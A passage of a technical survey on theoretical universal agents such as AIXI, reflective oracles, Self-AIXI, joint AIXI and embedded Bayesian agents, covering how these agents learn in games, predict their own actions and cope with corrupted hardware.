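If the players do not know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails and player 2 always shows heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Dogmatic priors make each player expect a reward of 0 forever if it departs from its pattern, so neither does, even though either could earn 1 in every round by responding to the other's pattern.

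Thompson sampling corrects this, because the player acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time. If the threatening hypothesis has 100 times the weight of its only rival, the player still acts on the rival in about one draw in 101. If the player then departs from the prescribed behavior, a single reward refutes the threat.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every computable game and every ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are their strategies. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to one, because otherwise a draw from the prior may never produce an environment.

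As with BayesExp, the guarantee does not protect a player from inescapable traps. Players may also never learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Convergence does not imply a good outcome either. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that two Thompson samplers may end up defecting forever in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The result depends on their priors and on chance.

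### The shared oracle

All these results assume that the players use the same oracle. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. The equilibria are both showing heads, both showing tails and both choosing at random. One reflective oracle leads both players to show heads, and another leads both to show tails. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, both predict wrongly and earn 0.

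Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that uses O to model both itself and its environment. The convergence results still hold if the real environment never queries an oracle, as long as that environment belongs to the class.

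Reflective AIXI is also not fully embedded. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies it as "decoupled" because, although it can model a copy of itself in the environment, it does not treat its own computation as part of that environment.

Fallenstein and colleagues concede that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and conclude that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict each other. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address the problems of limited computation. An agent with AIXI's computing power doesn't need a calculator or a notepad, so the theory doesn't explain when a real agent should use one.

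Approximating the oracle does not produce a time-bounded agent that can model its equal. Suppose two agents each run the search by Leike and colleagues up to level k and then consult the resulting table. The search runs every program for only k steps, but each agent needs far more than k steps to finish the search. The table therefore treats both agents as programs without output and contains no useful information about either. Two small agents that only look up answers could model each other if a third machine calculated the table for them, but that machine would have to be more powerful than either agent. The table can be easy to find for a single simple game, such as matching pennies, where both answers are 1/2, but no such shortcut is known for the whole class.

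AIXI-tl needs no oracle, and a large enough computer could run it, but none of its candidate programs can simulate a copy of AIXI-tl within the time limit. Reflective AIXI predicts its copy by querying O instead of simulating it, but no computer can reliably answer those queries.

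## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own actions, which it plans by assuming that it will choose well in every later cycle. Reflective AIXI makes the same assumption about itself, although it can predict a copy of itself in the environment. Several other agents treat their own actions as data and predict them together with the percepts. Such an agent can learn that it does not always do what it planned, and it can learn about the world from its own behaviour.

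### Evidence or cause

Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It has two equally likely hypotheses: both players cooperate, or both defect. Each hypothesis covers the agent's own action as well as the other player's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such a hypothesis a universe.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent values each action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Learning that it had cooperated would rule out the universe in which both players defect, so cooperating is worth 3. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

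Under causal decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if it changed its action and everything else stayed the same. The other player then cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting has an expected payoff of 3, so the agent defects. An evidential agent updates the weights of its hypotheses on the action it is considering, while a causal agent updates them only on percepts.

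Evidential reasoning can go wrong when an action is a symptom of a problem but not a cause of it. Suppose robots with failing batteries recharge more often than healthy ones. An evidential robot that knows this may avoid the charger because recharging would be evidence that its battery is failing, even though staying away does nothing for the battery. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that a robot that can already read its battery level learns nothing more about the battery from its decision.

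*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential rule because the rule allows similar agents to cooperate and because it fits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and offer no easy way to calculate the effect of an intervention.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff's prior M to the whole string a₁e₁a₂e₂…, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. After a history h and an action a, a hypothesis ν has the weight

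w(ν) · ν(ha) / M(ha),

where w(ν) is its prior weight and ν(ha) is the probability that it gives to everything so far, including the latest action. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's actions well therefore has more influence on the agent's predictions of percepts.

An agent might start with two equally weighted hypotheses about its actions and rewards. Under the first, it takes action B with probability 0.9, and B earns a reward of 1. Under the second, it takes B with probability 0.1, and B earns a reward of 0. An agent that updates only on percepts values B at 0.5. Joint AIXI treats taking B as evidence for the first hypothesis, which raises that hypothesis's weight to 0.9, so it values B at 0.9.

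Joint AIXI then plans ahead as AIXI does, taking the maximum over actions in every future cycle. Wyeth and Hutter call this rule somewhat short-sighted because its prediction of the next percept does not account for the actions the agent intends to take later.

The agent's own actions are a harder problem because Joint AIXI is not computable. Its actions need not follow any hypothesis in its class, so the usual proof that predictions converge does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

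Wyeth and Hutter's test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward equals the action. This is the copying pattern that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn, with actions at the odd positions and rewards at the even ones. They conclude that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than one. The product of the probabilities it gives the correct rewards then falls to zero, whereas AIXI's product never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment, whatever the actions.

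The reflective predictor learns this pattern through a hypothesis that uses the predictor's own forecasts for the irregular bits. Joint AIXI's hypothesis class may not contain one, because no program can approximate joint AIXI's forecasts from below.

Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one partly solves the problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled distribution learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even with adversarial actions, as long as the interaction never ends. In the copying environment, the probability of the wrong reward must therefore become negligible compared with that of the correct one. Joint AIXI's remaining problem is that its unscaled predictions add up to less than one, which is usually taken to mean that it keeps expecting the interaction to end.

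The repair gives no bound on how long learning takes. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random environments, though this is an open problem.

Neither theorem describes how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. It may never produce the sequence of actions that defeats it, so it might do well in every reasonable environment. The positive theorem does not guarantee good choices either, because it covers only predictions on the history that the agent follows.

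Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids the failure. It converts every joint hypothesis into an environment, then weights these environments only by how well they predicted percepts. The total probability it assigns to the percepts is always at least a fixed fraction of what AIXI assigns, so it learns the copying environment whatever actions the agent takes. The mixture can still include evidential hypotheses, but they gain no weight from predicting the agent's actions.

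### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions for a different reason. AIXI plans from scratch in every cycle, whereas game-playing programs such as MuZero reuse some of their planning by training a network to predict the moves that their search selects. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of that method.

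Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. When it takes an action a, each policy π in the second mixture has its weight multiplied by

π(a) / ζ(a),

where both probabilities depend on the history. The mixture ζ thus becomes a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. In each cycle Self-AIXI takes

arg max(a) of [expected reward for a + γ · (expected value of continuing as ζ predicts)],

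where γ is the discount per cycle. It optimises only the current action and uses its forecast of itself for all the later ones.

Each choice is at least as good as what ζ would have done, by the agent's own estimates. The choice then becomes part of the history, and ζ learns to predict it. If ζ has learned to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, adding another step gives roughly the result of looking two steps ahead, and so on. This learning is meant to replace AIXI's exhaustive search through future actions.

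Self-prediction also addresses a weakness of AIXI-tl, whose claimed values don't account for the chance that it will switch to a worse candidate. An accurate model of the whole agent would predict the switch.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI under two assumptions. The expected difference between the best possible value and Self-AIXI's value, both under ξ, tends to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces in any environment of the class. If ξ's predictions meet a further condition, the two agents' expected rewards in the true environment also converge. In small experiments with context trees, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

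The first assumption is that ζ's class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. This is a grain-of-truth condition, and as in games, adding the missing policy to the class may not satisfy it. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes satisfy the condition. Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle does.

### An agent that doesn't trust itself to swim

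The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns actions that the agent does not take. Wyeth gives an example, credited to a researcher known as Diffractor, of how this assumption can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach a better island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose the first island gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, including the one in which the agent jumps. After jumping, swimming gives 1 in every later cycle and sinking gives 0. Let γ be 0.9, and scale values so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. AIXI expects to swim, so it values jumping at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

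Self-AIXI evaluates actions using its model of itself. Suppose the model predicts that the agent will stay on land, but that it would swim with probability 0.4 if it were in the water. Jumping is then worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41 and staying is worth 0.5, so Self-AIXI stays. It never observes what it does in the water, so the model can remain wrong.

The second assumption rules this case out. It limits the gap between the best possible value and the value of behaving as the self-model predicts. On average, the gap after the worst possible action must be less than 1/γ (here about 1.11) times the gap after the actions the self-model predicts. The gap is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 after staying and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after jumping, which is 1.33 times as large. The condition would hold only if the predicted chance of swimming were above one half, and the agent would then jump anyway. In this example, Wyeth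 is right that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion".

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic classes of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this by showing that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment in which such an agent never converges to the best policy under its own mixture. The proof adapts Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors and holds even though the agent's hypothesis class contains the truth. An agent that looks further ahead over time does converge, but it has to do more and more of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

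### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, updating the weights of policies only on its actions and the weights of environments only on its percepts. The embedded Bayesian agent of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead has a single mixture ρ over universes, each of which generates both actions and percepts. It updates the weights after each action and again after each percept. An ideal version plans over an infinite horizon, while simpler ones look k steps ahead and then rely on ρ's forecast of their own behaviour.

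The new agent uses the same kind of mixture as Joint AIXI, but its hypothesis class also contains universes that include agents like itself. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions about itself and all other agents converge to the truth.

A single mixture can represent the belief that two agents are alike. Suppose each of two players either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. If the agent thinks they are unrelated, all four combinations have probability 1/4. If it is certain that they are copies, only the two matching combinations remain, with probability 1/2 each. The paper measures this coupling by

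log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w(π, ν) is the prior probability of a universe with policy π and environment ν, and the other two terms are the probabilities of its parts. For the copies, w(π, ν) is 1/2 and the product of the parts is 1/4, so the coupling is 1 bit. The bound on the agent's total prediction loss also falls by 1 bit, from 2 to 1. If the coupling is zero in every universe, the agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

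Under a prior based on program length, some coupling is unavoidable. A program for a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent needs to include the agent's code only once, so it can be nearly 1,000 bits shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents of that size. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the Solomonoff prior is coupled for every universal machine. The amount of coupling depends on the machine and on how complex the agents are, since two players that always defect have such short programs that sharing one saves very few bits.

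### When similar agents cooperate

The paper analyzes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. In each round, both agents get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent optimizes only for the current round. Its prior assigns probability α to both players following the same policy, and 1 − α to their policies being drawn independently from a single prior over policies.

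Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects in the first k rounds, provided that the other player does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the players are copies are

α : (1 − α) · mₖ.

Matching moves are more likely if the players are copies, because a single draw then determines both moves, whereas independent players match only if two separate draws agree. With these payoffs, cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player, so the agent cooperates once it considers a copy more likely than an independent player.

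As an invented example, suppose α is 0.2 and mₖ falls from 1 at the start to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds. The right-hand side of the odds is then 0.8, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16 in the first four rounds. Both agents defect for three rounds, while evidence that they are alike builds up, and cooperate from the fourth. If mₖ never fell below 0.25, because the prior gave that much weight to policies that always defect, both agents would defect forever.

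An ordinary Bayesian agent can behave the same way if one of its hypotheses is an environment that copies its action, like the mirror hypothesis in the earlier game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the same condition on α applies. But the ordinary agent wrongly believes that its action causes the other player's, while the embedded agent treats its action only as evidence of what the other player will do. The paper adds that a large prior weight is easier to justify for a universe with two identical agents than for a special copying environment. That is reasonable for someone who knows the rules of the game, but a prior based only on program length may favour the copying environment, whose program is very short.

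The general theorem concerns a new kind of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium. In it, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its action is correlated with the other agents' actions, and these beliefs match what actually happens. If every agent's mixture includes the true universe and rules out no history, play in a repeated game eventually gets arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

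Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium, so under the theorem the agents may cooperate but need not. The guarantee is even weaker in environments where the agents also have to learn their rewards. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies is then an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, because an agent may believe that any action it never takes would be disastrous.

### The reflective universal inductor

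These results need a hypothesis class that contains the agents themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs two such classes. In one, programs consult a new kind of oracle, which gives them access to a predictor called the reflective universal inductor. In the other, they consult a reflective oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of any program that can consult it. The new oracle answers questions about a single object, the universal mixture ρ over all programs that can consult the oracle:

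Is ρ's probability that the next bit is b, after the history h, greater than p?

The oracle thus depends on ρ, and ρ depends on programs that use the oracle. The paper proves that a consistent pair of oracle and ρ exists for every suitable prior, though there may be more than one such pair.

As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries whether ρ gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, then prints the opposite of the answer. Because ρ learns every program in its class, it can give the wrong bit the higher probability only finitely often. From some point on, ρ's probability is exactly 1/2 and the answers are random.

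When programs never finish, a reflective oracle arbitrarily divides their missing probability between 0 and 1, which affects the mixture. The inductor instead leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's prior does.

The inductor is less flexible than a reflective oracle because all agents that use it must share one prior, while agents with different priors can use the same oracle. Programs that query the inductor must also fix a limit on their number of queries before they print each bit. An agent can estimate ρ's probabilities to any chosen precision within such a limit, but exact values and plans with an infinite horizon may need infinitely many queries. The paper's agents therefore look kₜ steps ahead in cycle t with an error of at most εₜ. Their hypothesis class includes the agents themselves, and they approach equilibrium if kₜ grows without bound and εₜ shrinks to zero.

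No computer can answer the inductor's queries in general, because the diagonal argument against computable predictors applies to ρ too.

### Corrupted actions

An agent that predicts its later actions need not assume that it will control them. In July 2025 Wyeth proposed an agent that uses this to deal with damage to its own hardware. Its full description is action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth's shorter name for it is self-reflective AIXI. In each cycle it takes

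arg max(a) of the expected discounted reward, given the history and a.

The agent takes the expectation under a universal mixture over actions and percepts, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. It predicts its own later actions from this mixture, as Self-AIXI does from ζ, whereas joint AIXI assumes that it will pick the best action in later cycles.

Wyeth's main example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Suppose working properly in such a room is worth 1, misbehaving is worth 0, and staying outside is worth 0.5. AIXI values entering at 1 no matter how often it has misbehaved there, because it always plans to behave properly next time. If the robot has misbehaved on four visits out of five, self-reflective AIXI comes to value entering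 at about 0.2, so it stays outside.

Wyeth argues that, under some strong assumptions, the agent eventually chooses nearly optimal actions despite the corruption. The environment, the policy and the rule that corrupts the actions must all be computable with the oracle, and every action must keep at least some fixed chance of occurring. If the corruption only occasionally replaces the chosen action at random, the agent picks the best action given this risk.

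The new agent, however, does not learn to compensate for systematic corruption of its actions. If something always swaps left and right, the agent selects "left" when it wants to go left, and goes right. Wyeth's earlier variant of AIXI, which recalculates what it would have done in the past, can learn to compensate for the swap. Wyeth defends the new agent by arguing that a decision theory should identify the action one wants to take, assuming one has control.

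The robot stays out of the contaminated room because it doesn't trust its own later actions, but the swimmer stays on its island for the same reason. An agent that plans all its future actions jumps into the water, but it also returns to the radiation. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is unavoidable.

Wyeth tried to prove that the new agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following the same rule. A later note on the post marks the theorem as "currently broken", because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

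According to the post, the choice between these designs matters less with a reflective oracle, because a single mixture over actions and percepts then differs from Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures by at most a constant factor. With enough experience, either agent can therefore learn what the other assumes at the start, though the constant factor can still decide a game that the agent plays only once. Without the oracle, this result fails, as it does for joint AIXI in the copying environment.

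### What each design has to compute

| Agent | Model of its own actions | Planning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Part of one universal mixture | Whole horizon | More than any computer can do |
| Self-AIXI | Separate mixture over policies | One step | The same for universal classes, plus a class that contains its own policy |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Part of a mixture over universes | Infinite horizon, or k steps | A reflective oracle |
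| Embedded agent with the inductor | Part of a mixture over universes | A growing number of steps | The inductor's oracle and a shared prior |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Part of one mixture over actions and percepts | One step | A reflective oracle |

None of these designs has a time-bounded version with a guarantee comparable to AIXI-tl's. Planning only one step ahead removes the search through all future actions, but the agent still has to weigh every hypothesis and work out the consequences of its own predicted behaviour.

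Self-AIXI comes closest, because its definition works with any pair of classes, including small ones. Context trees make both mixtures practical, but Catt and colleagues do not prove that such a class contains the resulting agent's policy. They also mention a class of simple probability measures whose mixture belongs to the class and takes only polynomial time to compute. This meets the grain-of-truth condition for a predictor, but an agent would also need a class of policies that contains its own policy, and choosing the best action takes more computation than prediction alone.

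Wyeth doubts time-bounded theories of any kind, because a complete one would have to be something like the best program for a given physical machine, which is most of what it takes to build AI. One line of research assigns probabilities to the results of calculations that an agent has not finished. According to Wyeth, the leading proposals outperform every method that runs in polynomial time but need exponential time to run.
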